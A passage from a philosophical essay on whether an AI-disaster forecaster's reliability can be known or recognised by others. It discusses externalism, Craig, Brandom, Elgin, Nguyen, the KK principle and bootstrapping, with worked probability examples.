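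Either reply might justify beliefs about one's own pain or the cup, but neither does much to support Ada's forecast. Nobody is directly acquainted with the events of 2040. And if 20% feels right to her, 1% presumably feels right to Ben, so the feeling gives her no reason to think she is more accurate than he is.

Bergmann's dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who makes awareness a condition on *every* justified belief. But an internalist can avoid it, like the regress about credentials, by requiring a reason only in unusual cases such as Ada's disaster forecasts. The internalist must then explain why those forecasts require a reason when memory doesn't.

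### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa's distinction between two kinds of knowledge could reconcile externalists with Lehrer. Animal knowledge requires an appropriate connection between belief and fact, while reflective knowledge also requires a view of how one's belief is connected to the truth. Mattey suggests that externalists are describing animal knowledge and Lehrer is describing reflective knowledge. On this reading, Truetemp has animal knowledge of the temperature, "of a peculiarly bionic sort", but lacks reflective knowledge. Mattey thinks this leaves nothing to argue about, and Lehrer calls the dispute over whether animals know things verbal.

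Goldman made a similar concession in 1988, when he distinguished beliefs formed by good methods from beliefs for which nobody could blame the believer. A belief can have either property without the other. Lehrer and Stewart Cohen had imagined someone whom a demon deceives about everything she perceives. She does the best she can, so her beliefs are blameless even though her methods are unreliable. Ben could be in a milder version of her position if he has been careful and is wrong about AI for reasons he couldn't have discovered.

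Assuming that Ada has knowledge of the probability at all, the distinction settles what to call her state, but not what she should do with her forecast. BonJour argues that externalist verdicts remain conditional for the person who has to use them, so Ada can say only that her belief is justified if her method is reliable. To decide whether to bet on her forecast, she has to use what is available to her.

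### The record of error in AI forecasting

Norman has no evidence about clairvoyants, but Ada knows that many people who forecast AI were confident and wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Others have been just as sure that AI would not soon do things that it did a few years later. Presumably most of these people found their own reasoning as convincing as Ada finds hers.

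This puts Ada closer to Maud than to Norman. Samantha had evidence, which turned out to be misleading, that the President was somewhere else. The record of past forecasts gives Ada a reason to doubt the kind of judgement that produced her 20%, but unlike Samantha's evidence, it isn't direct evidence against what she predicts. It is also weaker than Maud's evidence, because Maud's friends argued that nobody has her power, while the record of AI forecasting is compatible with a few people being good at it.

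Fumerton goes further, suggesting that merely noticing that one has no way to check a belief's source is a defeater. That seems too strong, since a student who reads about scepticism and notices that she can't check her senses without using them would then lose her justification for believing that she has hands. A record of error, by contrast, is evidence of actual failures in one field and doesn't cast doubt on eyesight or memory. It therefore also explains why a forecaster needs a reason to trust her disaster forecasts but not her memory.

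Ada could dispute the record. People who say 90% should be wrong one time in ten, so a wrong forecast isn't always a bad one, and spectacular failures are easier to remember than dull successes. She might also say that she doesn't belong with people who announced dates for human-level machines, since she only gave a probability. The generality problem makes it hard to say which forecasters she does belong with. But nearly every forecaster can find something that sets her apart from those who failed, and the difference doesn't count for much unless it has some connection with accuracy.

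Suppose the record stands. For probabilities, a defeater needn't remove a belief altogether, and it may only require moving the number. Say that one in ten confident forecasters is reliable about questions like this, and that Ada has no evidence about which group she is in. If she is reliable, the right figure is 20%. If she isn't, her method tells her nothing, and she would fall back on, say, 5%. Her overall probability should then be

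0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%

The same reasoning applies to nine unreliable forecasters who have the same evidence and also say 20%, each about a different possible disaster. In that sense the record defeats the reliable and the unreliable alike. But if the right probability is 20% for Ada's forecast and 5% for each of the others, discounting all ten to 6.5% makes the group more accurate on average and Ada, its one reliable member, less accurate. Announcing f when the right probability is p adds (f − p)² to a forecaster's expected Brier score. Discounting cuts this extra penalty from 0.0225 to about 0.0002 for each of the nine and raises it from zero to about 0.018 for Ada. The average extra penalty for all ten falls from about 0.020 to 0.002.

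An externalist could deny that Ada has a defeater. Srinivasan thinks Charles, the new member of the Oxford college, may keep his belief even though someone he trusts tells him he is oversensitive. Ada might likewise be entitled to disregard a record that is misleading in her case. The other nine, though, would disregard it with the same confidence. An externalist can reply that externalism is an account of who is justified, not advice. But then Casper and Maud look justified too, which most externalists wanted to avoid.

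Accepting the defeater is more natural for an externalist. With a no-defeater clause about evidence, she has to say that Ada isn't justified in believing 20%, however reliable Ada is, so she agrees with BonJour about this case. The awkward consequence is that a reliable forecaster who had never heard of the earlier failures would be justified in saying 20%, while Ada, who has read about them, would not. The externalist could extend the clause to evidence that a person ought to have looked up, but that brings back the duties that externalists complained about in BonJour.

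Ada can accept the defeater and still be reliable. Like Lackey's doctor, whose diagnoses are good although she doubts them, Ada could report what her method gives without believing it. She could say that her method gives 20% but that her own probability is 6.5%, given how often people like her have been wrong. If she published only the 6.5%, readers wouldn't see the 20%, which might be the only information worth having.

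She could also try to defeat the defeater. If the failed forecasts shared a fault, such as treating progress on one kind of task as progress on all of them, and she could show that her method avoids it, she would have grounds for putting her chance of being reliable above one in ten. If she put it at one in two, the same calculation would give 12.5%. But she would then have a reason of her own to trust her method, which is what BonJour said Norman lacked.

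## The view that an expert must be detectable by others

If Ada finds a reason to trust her method, it will help other people only if they can see it too. Some philosophers think this bears on whether she knows anything or is an expert at all. On their view, we have words like "know" and "expert" so that we can pick out people worth asking, and someone nobody could pick out is at best a very odd example of an expert.

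### Craig's good informant

Edward Craig developed this idea in his 1990 book *Knowledge and the State of Nature*. He asked what people need the concept of knowledge for, rather than what knowledge is. People can't find out everything for themselves, so they have to ask each other and need some way of telling whom to ask.

Craig imagined a small, cooperative community whose members talk face to face. One of them wants to know whether a tiger is coming. Fred, who is up a tree, is more likely to know than Mabel, who is in a cave. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list what the inquirer wants from Fred. He should be likely enough to be right for her purposes, honest, within reach, understandable and able to convince her. She must also be able to detect that he is a good informant. Craig thought these features describe the typical case and aren't strict conditions,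 so one unusual counterexample doesn't refute his account.

The inquirer can't choose Fred by checking his answer, because she doesn't yet know whether there is a tiger. She needs what philosophers call an indicator property, something she can observe that correlates with being right about tigers, such as being up a tree. An examiner, by contrast, already has the answers. The people who could check on the chicken-sexer and Radford's student were examiners, whereas a minister who asks Ada about 2040 is an inquirer.

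Craig also required that people correctly *believe* that the property correlates with being right. Suppose that people who have studied industrial accidents are good at forecasting AI disasters, and that Ada has studied such accidents for years. Anyone can read this in her CV, but nobody knows that it matters. To find out, they would have to compare forecasters with and without this background over many AI disasters, and too few have happened. So Ada could have an indicator property that everyone can see without being detectable as an expert. People do look for a good record, which Ada has, but Ben has one too, so it doesn't distinguish her from him.

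### Objectivisation

People often say that someone knows a thing even when they themselves can't detect that the person knows it. Craig explained this by "objectivisation", in which a concept becomes less tied to the needs of whoever is using it. People start to recommend informants to each other, and someone who recommends Fred can't foresee how much will depend on Fred's answer, so the standard of reliability rises. Detectability by the inquirer becomes less important, because a recommendation can replace a mark she could see for herself. Members of a group may also stop caring whether each of them can get the information, as long as one of them can. By the end of this process, as MacBain (2004) explains in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, a good informant needs only a property that *someone* can detect.

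Jonathan Dancy and Klemens Kappel think nothing is left of the requirement, while Michael Hannon thinks a knower must still be recognisable in principle by someone. If someone must be able to detect Ada before the decision, she fails the requirement, though an employee with private evidence meets it because her colleagues can recognise her. If it is enough that someone could detect Ada eventually, she may meet it too, since researchers with far more cases to study might one day work out that her method was good. Most externalists could accept a requirement that weak.

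One of Craig's own arguments suggests how far to take the objectivisation of knowledge. Peter Unger had argued for scepticism by treating it as absolute. Craig replied, in the chapter *Objectivisation and scepticism. Unger's first account* (1990), that no practical need would push the process that far. People do seem to have a practical need, though, to apply the concept to informants they can't detect in time. They say that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the sun, and Kusch and McKenna read this as saying that he was a good informant *then*. Such judgements help people work out which methods to trust next time. If researchers discover in 2100 that Ada's method was good, they will have the same reason to say that she knew. It is harder to think of a use for the concept if nobody could *ever* detect her.

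Dancy also objects more directly that people who are ill want a healer they can recognise, but being recognisable is no part of being a doctor. MacBain replies that Craig is constructing a practical version of the concept rather than defining it, and that recommending someone as a knower certifies her for everybody's purposes. This explains how recommendations work, but nobody has recommended Ada. Dancy's comparison seems right about her and about Goldman's expert who has just arrived in town.

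Richard Feldman describes a person who knows something and won't tell anyone. MacBain thinks such a person ought to pass the information on, so her silence doesn't show that knowing differs from being a good informant. Craig had a simpler answer to cases like this, which Kusch and McKenna think nobody can improve on: a concept can exist because it meets a need even if some uses of it don't meet that need. But this answer concedes most of the externalist's position. If a person can know something without being of use to any inquirer, the fact that nobody can identify Ada as an expert shows only that she can't meet the need other people have for the concept, not that she lacks knowledge or expertise.

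Hilary Kornblith goes further and denies that flagging informants is essential to knowledge, since animals know things without flagging informants. He compares knowledge to gold, whose social role depends largely on its properties, such as its rarity. An externalist could add that people look for reliable informants because reliability was already worth having. Kusch and McKenna answer that biologists and sociologists may study different things that they both call knowledge, and that the concept may have several functions. They may be right, but if the concept has several functions, Ada's undetectability rules out only one of them, flagging informants.

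### Brandom on calling someone reliable

Robert Brandom connects reliability with other people in a different way. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he argues that calling a belief knowledge means attributing the belief to someone, treating her as entitled to it, and endorsing it oneself. He agrees with externalists that her reliability can entitle her to the belief even if she can't give reasons for it. But in his view, anyone who calls her reliable is endorsing an inference from "she believes it" to "it is true".

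His example is an archaeologist who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery by looking. She doesn't trust this ability and always runs laboratory tests before she publishes. Her colleagues have watched her for years and do trust it, so when she says that a fragment looks Toltec, they conclude that it is. Her reliability gives them, but not her, a reason to believe this.

Ada has no such colleagues. An admirer who inferred from "Ada says 20%" that the probability is about 20% would have no good grounds for doing so. Only readers of the example are entitled to that inference, because they have been told that she is reliable. The same is true of any imaginary expert whom nobody can detect, since whoever makes up the example has to vouch for her. This doesn't show that there are no such experts. Nobody can name a tree that no one has ever thought about, but there are presumably plenty of them. Brandom's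 account is about what people do when they *call* Ada reliable, and she may be reliable even if nobody can justifiably call her so.

Brandom has another argument, based on the generality problem, that might close this gap. Suppose a man is looking at the only real barn in a county that also contains 999 convincing barn façades. Within the county, he is bad at identifying barns. If the other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, he is good at it within the state, and if façades are common in the rest of the country, he is bad at it within the country. Brandom argues that no fact about the world makes one of these areas the right one for judging his reliability. If only people's interests can determine which area is right, there might be no fact about whether Ada is reliable until somebody with a purpose chooses which questions to count.

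Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that a façade matters more if the man is more likely to end up in front of it, so the answer needn't be arbitrary. For a forecaster, this would mean giving most weight to the questions she is most likely to face. That works better for someone who answers questions every week than for someone who makes a single forecast about a disaster. But even if Brandom is right, choosing which questions count doesn't show how well someone answers them. A minister could decide that only large AI disasters before 2040 count and still have no idea how good Ada is at forecasting them.

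Brandom adds that knowledge based on reliability without reasons has to be exceptional, because it is unclear whether a community whose members could never give reasons would have beliefs at all. Zalabardo points out that people can have reasons that aren't good enough. Someone who wrongly thinks her neighbour never touches alcohol might, for that reason alone, correctly believe that the neighbour is drinking water. Beliefs with inadequate reasons could therefore be common even if beliefs with no reasons are rare. Ada also has reasons, though they may not be good enough, so Brandom's argument doesn't show that people in her position are rare.

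### Elgin's objection

The philosopher Catherine Elgin accepts that people need visible marks to choose informants, but she objects that relying on these marks excludes equally informed people who lack them. If all the members of a club know its password and only members wear the club tie, the tie is an excellent way to identify someone who knows the password. A waiter who has overheard the password is just as well informed, but nobody will ask him. Elgin thinks this does him an injustice, whether or not "knowing" something requires having a public mark.

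The marks that people use to recognise experts also tend to reflect how their society treats different groups. Craig suggested that confidence is often a good mark, but a girl who keeps hearing that girls are bad at maths may give correct answers hesitantly. The early Royal Society admitted only gentlemen, on the theory that men with money and status had no reason to lie, so it lost the expertise of instrument makers, navigators and apothecaries. Its members were also reluctant to question each other's word, so they had little incentive to repeat each other's experiments.

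For AI forecasters, the obvious marks of expertise are a job at a leading AI company, a university post or a place at a well-known research organisation. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 forecasters are reliable on long-range questions. Fifty of the 1,000 hold such a position, and 20 of those 50 are reliable. Then 40% of the people with positions are reliable, compared with about 8% of the others (80 out of 950), so holding a position is a good mark of reliability. But anyone who consults only those 50 people will miss 80 of the 100 reliable forecasters.

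Excluding people matters to the person asking if they know things that the others don't. Elgin notes that if nearly everyone can give directions to a street, an inquirer loses nothing by asking only some of them. Forecasters are less interchangeable, because people outside the companies may notice risks that employees have reasons to play down, just as nurses often know things about a patient that the doctor doesn't.

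Elgin's remedy is to look for signs that a person is trustworthy as well as for social marks. Even when people don't know whether someone is right, they can often tell whether she is sincere, careful with evidence and honest about the limits of her competence. They can also consider what she stands to lose by speaking. A nurse who contradicts a doctor probably thinks she has strong grounds, and so does an employee who risks her job by publishing an alarming forecast.

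This would help an unrecognised expert, such as a careful forecaster without an institution whose good scores nobody has looked up. It would help Ada much less, because others have no way to recognise her as an expert. Ben may be just as sincere and careful as she is. The employee's courage is evidence that she believes her forecast, but it falls short of evidence that the forecast is accurate.

### Nguyen's cognitive islands

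Elgin assumes that people can usually learn enough about a topic to judge who is good at it. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, considers domains where they can't, because it takes expertise to recognise an expert. He calls a domain a cognitive island if it is both "subtle" and "isolated". A domain is subtle if people without expertise have no test for it. Number theory is subtle because most people can't tell a good proof from nonsense, whereas anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. A domain is isolated if it isn't connected to any field that does have such a test. Particle physics is subtle but not isolated, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are probably islands.

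Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are no use to anybody, since novices can't identify them and other experts don't need them. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between novice and expert. If a friend usually reaches the same conclusions as you but much faster, you can rely on her in an emergency. If you know that you have a blind spot about race, you can rely on someone whose judgement you have found good on other moral questions. You can even recognise that someone is better than you. Nguyen's example is an adviser who keeps producing arguments that you hadn't thought of and that, on reflection, you prefer to your own.

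Ben could recognise Ada in this way if she repeatedly pointed out things he had missed and he changed his forecasts as a result. She would then be detectable, although a minister who couldn't follow their arguments would have to take Ben's word for it.

But this works only if one's own judgement is already roughly right. A racist who looks for moral guidance will choose another racist and become more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and thinks it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Forecasters who are already worried about AI may find Ada's arguments more insightful, while those who aren't may prefer Ben's, and each group will take its choice of expert as confirmation of its views. Listening to everyone equally may not help either. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, which Nguyen describes, it gave good results only if the more confident people were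 also more likely to be right.

For the same reason, Nguyen thinks an island can't have a "public licence", his term for a generally accepted way of identifying and ranking experts. People who disagree about the subject will disagree about who is good at it, so they can't settle their dispute by asking the experts.

### How far long-range AI forecasting fits

A layperson in 2041 will be able to see whether there has been a large AI disaster, so long-range AI forecasting isn't subtle in the way that number theory is. Nguyen says that a forecast of rain for tomorrow is simply "not yet verifiable". But a forecaster's probability is harder to check than whether the event happened, since a single outcome is weak evidence about whether, say, 20% was a good estimate. Some outcomes also take judgement to recognise, and people may go on arguing about whether AGI has arrived.

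The domain does have obvious connections with AI engineering and short-range forecasting, but those fields don't depend on it. Working reactors are evidence for particle physics because engineers used particle physics to build them. Engineers don't use Ada's disaster forecasts to build AI systems, and nobody needs them to predict next year's test scores. Ada relies on the engineers and short-range forecasters, but their successes are little evidence of whether she is reliable. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are better connected to engineering. If a company builds a larger model because it expects a particular improvement, other people can see whether the improvement comes.

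Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamps" for domains that aren't strictly islands but are so hard to check that they work like islands for a while. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash. The term seems to fit most long-range AI forecasting. Forecasts of capabilities a year or two ahead are fairly easy to check, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive are much harder. Forecasts of disasters are the closest to a true island at the time someone has to act on them, even though everyone will eventually see what happened.

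Ada is worse off in one respect than an expert on one of Nguyen's islands, because people with enough expertise of their own can recognise that expert, while nobody can recognise Ada, however much they know about AI.

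## Whether knowing brings knowledge that one knows

Suppose Ada's method is good enough to give her knowledge about the chance of an AI disaster. She still can't tell that she is any better at this than Ben. Can she know something about the chance and yet be unable to know that she knows it? Goldman thought this kind of thing was possible, but a long tradition is against him. According to a list by Hintikka that Das and Salow repeat in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Spinoza all held some version of the KK principle. If K stands for "she knows that", the principle is

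Kp → KKp

or, in words, if she knows p, then she knows that she knows p.

The claim that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it is too demanding if read literally. A person may know the way to the station without ever asking herself whether she does, and a toddler may know things without having the concept of knowledge. So many defenders claim only that someone who knows p is *in a position to know* that she knows p, meaning roughly that she would know this if she thought about it properly.

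### The argument from externalism

Many externalists have thought that their view refutes KK almost immediately. Okasha's *On a flawed argument against the KK principle* (2013) sets out their reasoning step by step. Applied to Ada, the reasoning is as follows.

1. Ada knows p.
2. She doesn't know that her belief in p came from a reliable method.
3. To know p is to have a true belief in p that came from a reliable method.
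4. So if she knew that she knew p, she would know that she had a true belief from a reliable method.
5. But by step 2 she doesn't know this, so she doesn't know that she knows p.

The mistake is in step 4, which replaces "knows p" with its definition inside a description of what Ada knows. A child can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H₂O, even though water is H₂O. In the same way, Ada could know that she knows p without having heard of reliabilism. Philosophers call this an intensional fallacy. Okasha quotes six authors who seem to commit it, one of them in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on KK.

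A reliabilist should instead apply the definition to the outer "knows". Ada then knows that she knows p if she believes that she knows p, she does know p, and her belief that she knows p came from a reliable method. So her second-level knowledge depends on how good she is at judging what she knows, and she needn't have any view about her forecasting method. Suppose she assumes that she knows whatever she believes. If all her other beliefs happen to be knowledge, this arrogant habit never leads her wrong, and a simple reliabilist has to count the beliefs it produces as knowledge too.

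Alexander Bird and Richard Pettigrew replied to Okasha in 2019 by repairing the argument. They imagine a man, Goldman, who knows that knowledge requires a reliable method. He also knows that the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma, but he doesn't know whether he learned this in a reliable way. If he knew that he knew it, he could work out that his method was reliable. He doesn't know that his method was reliable, so he doesn't know that he knows the capital, and KK is false. This argument avoids the fallacy because Goldman makes the inference himself.

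The repair works if there could be such a man. A defender of KK can answer that anyone who knows the theory and knows where the capital is can work out that his method was reliable, so the man is less ignorant than described. But then he has learned that his method was reliable without testing it, which is hard to believe.

### The margin-for-error argument

Timothy Williamson's argument against KK needs no definition of knowledge. It relies mainly on the premise that a person knows something only if it would still have been true in the slightly different situations that she can't tell apart from her own. Das and Salow illustrate this with Mr Magoo, who judges the heights of trees to within 5 inches. He can know that a 100-inch tree is at least 95 inches tall, but not that it is at least 98, because he could easily have thought the same about a 95-inch tree.

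Suppose there is a fact about the chance of a disaster, and Ada can judge it to within 5 percentage points. She believes that the chance is at least 10%. If it is 12%, she is right, but she could easily have believed the same thing if it had been 8%, so she doesn't know that the chance is at least 10%. She knows this only if the chance is at least 15%.

She knows the chance is at least 10% only if it is at least 15%. To know that she knows this, she needs the same margin again, so the chance must be at least 20%.

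If the true chance is 17%, Ada can't tell her situation apart from those in which it is between 12% and 22%. The chance is at least 10% in all of them, so she can know this. But she can't rule out the situations in which she wouldn't know it, such as the one at 12%, so she can't know that she knows it.

The table continues the calculation, assuming that Ada knows everything her margin allows.

| What Ada has | Lowest true chance at which she has it for "at least 10%" | Strongest claim for which she has it if the true chance is 20% |
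|---|---|---|
| She knows it | 15% | At least 15% |
| She knows that she knows it | 20% | At least 10% |
| She knows that she knows that she knows it | 25% | At least 5% |
| One level more | 30% | At least 0%, which is trivial |

A 5-point margin is optimistic for a question of this kind. If a forecaster could judge the chance only to within 15 points, it would have to be at least 25% for her to know that it was at least 10%, and at least 40% for her to be able to know that she knew this.

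In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson traces the result to a general fact about telling things apart. You may be able to distinguish A from C even if you can't distinguish either from B. His example is a clock with a single hand and no marks, seen from a distance. He shows that KK fails in a wide range of models of someone looking at this clock, provided the models treat all positions of the hand alike and make positions that are closer together harder to tell apart. So the failure doesn't depend on simplifications such as a fixed margin that the observer knows exactly.

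### The premise that defenders reject

Most people who resist Williamson reject the premise about margins, as Srinivasan (2013) notes in *Are We Luminous?*, though she defends it herself. Williamson gives a similar argument about feeling cold. A woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. By the margin premise, she knows it only if she still feels cold a millisecond later, since she can't notice any change in that time. But then she knows it a millisecond later too, and repeating this reasoning implies that she still feels cold at noon, when she actually feels hot. Williamson concludes that at some point she feels cold without being able to know it. His critics think the argument looks too much like the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never stops a heap from being a heap.

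They also offer counterexamples. In one by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone drinks a glass of pure water and judges that it is pure. The person next to her has just won the lottery, and would have poisoned the water out of spite if the ticket had lost. The drinker could easily have been wrong, yet she seems to know that the water is pure. This may show that knowledge doesn't always require safety from error. It is less clear that the example helps with Ada, who could easily have been wrong because of the limits of her own judgement, not because of a stranger's bad luck.

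Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker have a more systematic reply, which Williamson describes and then criticises. They treat a knower rather like a measuring instrument. A person's state carries the information that p if, in normal conditions, she is in that state only when p is true. She knows p if her state carries this information and conditions are normal.

Suppose Ada's method gives a chance of 17%, and that in normal conditions it is never off by more than 5 points. Then in every normal situation in which it gives 17%, the true chance is between 12% and 22%. So if conditions are normal, she knows that the true chance is at least 10%, even if it is only 12%. Williamson would say that if the true chance is 12%, she could easily have had the same belief when it was 8%. Greco and Stalnaker can reply that a 9-point error would be abnormal, and that an abnormal situation doesn't matter unless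 she is in it. Since she knows in every normal situation in which her method gives 17%, her state also carries the information that she knows, and KK holds.

Bird and Pettigrew think this makes knowledge too easy. In their example, a traveller named Aneri looks at a station clock that has stopped at 12:05, which happens to be the right time. Aneri also knows that she has hands, so conditions must be normal, and she counts as knowing the time. Greco could say that conditions are normal for knowing about her hands but not for reading this clock. But then conditions might be normal for judging the chance of a disaster without being normal for judging whether one *knows* the chance, and the argument for KK would no longer work.

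Williamson objects that you can carry information without being able to use it. Your body's state carries exact information about your blood pressure, but you still have to measure your blood pressure to know what it is. He also doubts that whatever is normal is normally normal. Soon after women first got the vote, it was normal for them to vote, but it wasn't yet normal for this to be normal.

Das and Salow start from how people find out what they know. To decide whether to take your address book on holiday, you run through your friends' addresses rather than examine your own mind. If you can give them all, you conclude that you know them. People seem to follow the rule "if p, believe that you know p". When you apply this rule to something you know, the resulting belief is always true.

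At a true chance of 12%, though, Ada would apply this rule to a belief that isn't knowledge, and her conclusion would be false. That situation is very close to the one at 17%. Das and Salow answer that the false conclusion doesn't count against the one at 17%, because the two have different bases, a mere belief at 12% and knowledge at 17%. They think we should treat ordinary inferences the same way.

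Williamson replies that no one can sort bases so neatly. If the clock's hand moves by one degree, the observer's belief about its position should count as having the same basis as before, but not if the hand moves by 180 degrees. Yet if each one-degree move leaves the basis *exactly* the same, then 180 of them do too. What matters must be whether beliefs have similar bases, and the argument for KK fails because a series of small changes can produce a basis that is no longer similar to the first.

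Williamson's argument seems stronger, at least for a case like Ada's. The defenders can credit her with second-level knowledge at 17%, but only by setting aside the situation at 12%, which she cannot tell apart from her own.

### Statements that sound odd

Defenders of KK also appeal to the way people talk. It sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is." Das and Salow suggest that KK explains this. If someone is entitled to say that it is raining, she knows that it is, and by KK she can also know that she knows. If KK is false, the statement should be reasonable for some people to make.

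Dorst's *Abominable KK Failures* gives the more elaborate example of Kim, an unconfident student who knows that Padua is in Italy but can't know that she knows it. Suppose she is certain of exactly what she can know. Then she is certain that Padua is in Italy but leaves open that she doesn't know it. If she is coherent, she should also be certain that "even if I don't know it, Padua's in Italy." That sounds terrible, and it commits her to a strange bet. If she knows that Padua is in Italy, the bet is off. If she doesn't know, she wins one cent if it is in Italy and loses a dollar if it isn't. Kim should accept, even though she can win money only if she shouldn't have been certain that Padua is in Italy.

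Such examples are some evidence for KK, but an Oxford thesis, *Iteration and Preservation*, raises two problems for them. First, KK would make too many statements unacceptable. Suppose Ada says only "I don't know whether I know that." If KK is true and she knows that her statement is true, she can reason that if she had known, she could have known that she knew. She would then conclude that she doesn't know, which contradicts what she said. So nobody could know such a statement to be true, yet people make it without sounding absurd. Second, statements that aren't about knowledge can sound just as odd, such as "The wall is red, but there might be a red light shining on it."

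Forecasters also often say things that resemble the odd statements, such as "I put the chance at 20%, but I may not know what I'm talking about", which sounds like ordinary modesty. One explanation is that people hear the first half as a report of an estimate, not as a claim to know the chance. If so, a forecaster can publish a number and leave open whether she knows anything, even if KK is true.

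### People who don't believe the principle

Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, argue against KK from the fact that people disagree about it. Their example is Dudley, who says that he knows he has hands but denies that he has a hundred levels of this knowledge (knowing that he knows, and so on). He is sincere and never believes anything he knows to be false, so he doesn't *know* that he has all hundred levels. But if KK is true and he knows he has hands, he must have a hundred and one. A defender of KK therefore has to say that Dudley doesn't know he has hands, merely because he disagrees with her about philosophy.

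Greco (2012), in *Epistemic levels*, appeals to contextualism, the view that the standard for "knowing" varies with the conversation. Perhaps Dudley knows by everyday standards both that he has hands and that he knows this, but his philosophical doubts move the conversation to a stricter standard by which he knows neither. Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that, on this view, someone who denies having hundredfold knowledge of *anything* creates a context in which he knows nothing.

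The version of KK about being in a position to know is harder to refute, because Dudley might be in a position to know that he knows without actually knowing it. Against this version, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe Justine, who has read brilliant papers against KK and is justified in believing that she isn't in a position to know that she knows. They argue that someone justified in believing this isn't in a position to know the opposite. An externalist who thinks that knowledge depends only on reliability needn't accept that step. But Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the weaker version also explains less, since someone could be in a position to know that she knows, not actually know it, and so still have reason to make the odd statements.

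One of their smaller examples applies better to forecasting. Someone has seen 30 black ravens, which is enough to know that all ravens are black, but he wrongly thinks he would need to see 40, so he denies that he knows it. There is no agreed standard for how much evidence someone needs to know something about the future of AI, so a good forecaster could easily make the same mistake.

### What follows for Ada

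KK is a principle about knowledge, so it doesn't rule out reliable forecasters whom nobody can recognise as reliable. Its defenders can agree that Ada's method tends to give accurate probabilities and that nobody, including her, knows this. They deny only that such reliability could give her knowledge she can't recognise as knowledge. On their view, either she doesn't know that the chance is at least 10%, or she is in a position to know that she knows it.

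On the second option, if Das and Salow are right about how people find out what they know, Ada could learn that she knows just by thinking about the chance of a disaster, without looking at any scored forecasts. This wouldn't help a minister, because Ben could do the same with his 1%.

More levels of knowledge don't necessarily put a person in a better position either, as Salow shows in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*. You count the people in a lecture room and correctly get 350, but you could easily have been off by 5. You know that there are at most 355 people, but you don't know that you know it. Then a trustworthy oracle tells you that you didn't miscount by between 1 and 5. This rules out every number from 345 to 355 except 350, so you now know that there are exactly 350 people. It also rules out the situations in which you wouldn't have known this, so you can know that you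 know it many times over. The same goes for your knowledge that there are at most 355. But the oracle would have told you the same thing if there had been 360 people in the room, so you have no better reason than before to believe that there are at most 355. If Salow is right, a government should ask what evidence there is that Ada's forecast is accurate, rather than how many levels of knowledge she has.

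### The KR principle and easy knowledge

A principle that the philosopher Stewart Cohen named KR bears more directly on this evidence. According to KR, a source gives a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. KR is more demanding than KK in one respect, because it sets a condition for having any knowledge, whereas KK is about what a person can know once she has some. If KR is true, Norman and Truetemp don't know what their strange powers tell them, and Ada knows nothing about the chance of a disaster, however good her method is.

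If KR applies to every source, it leads to the regress about credentials, which is a strong reason to reject it. But rejecting it makes some knowledge suspiciously easy to get. Cohen imagines taking his son to buy a red table. The boy sees one that looks red but worries that it might be a white table under red lights. Cohen tells him not to worry, because the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. If sight gives us knowledge before we know anything about its reliability, it is hard to say what is wrong with this answer, even though nobody has checked the lights.

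The same problem arises for Vogel's Roxanne, who "confirms" her fuel gauge from its own readings, which philosophers call bootstrapping. If the gauge is reliable, after fifty looks she knows of fifty successes and no failures, which would normally be excellent evidence. Someone who rejects KR can say that she may not use the gauge to test itself, but they still have to explain why she can't conclude anything from fifty known successes.

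The best explanation seems to be that the procedure could never have given a bad result. If the gauge had been stuck on "full", Roxanne would have recorded the same fifty successes. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and Roxanne was certain to record these successes whether or not the gauge was reliable.

An externalist who accepts KK can reach the same conclusion in even fewer steps. Suppose Ada knows that the chance is at least 10%, knows that she knows it, and knows that knowledge requires a reliable method. She can then infer from a single forecast that her method is reliable. Bird and Pettigrew's man could do the same with the capital of Tanzania. Anyone who finds Roxanne's fifty readings unconvincing should be at least as suspicious of this inference, which is a reason to doubt that externalists can have KK so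 easily.

### A forecaster who checks herself

Real forecasters don't usually reason like Roxanne, but they can come close. Suppose that in January Ada forecasts that AI companies will have lost much of their ability to supervise their own systems by December. In December she reads the news and judges that they have. She does this with twenty such forecasts, finds that eighteen came true and concludes that her method works.

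This test isn't quite as empty as Roxanne's, because Ada could have changed her mind. If her judgements were mostly noise, those she made in January and December would often differ. But if she consistently exaggerates danger, she will do so in both months, and the two judgements will match.

Suppose, as before, that she has a one-in-ten chance of being reliable about disasters. Say that a reliable forecaster would pass this test 95% of the time, and that an unreliable one, who is usually biased but steady, would pass it 90% of the time. After Ada passes, the probability that she is reliable is

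(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%

which is hardly any change. Her overall probability of a disaster, which mixes 20% if she is reliable with 5% if she isn't, goes from 6.5% to about 6.6%.

A check on Ada's reliability is independent if the same fault in her judgement wouldn't distort it. She could write down in January what would count as losing the ability to supervise a system, and let someone who hasn't seen her forecasts decide in December whether it has happened. Suppose a reliable forecaster would pass this test 80% of the time and an unreliable one 30% of the time. If Ada passes, the probability that she is reliable rises to about 23%, and her probability of a disaster to about 8.4%. This assumes that the test is evidence about her disaster forecasts and not only about her forecasts of supervision. Even a reliable forecaster is less likely to pass this stricter test,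 but passing it is much stronger evidence of reliability.

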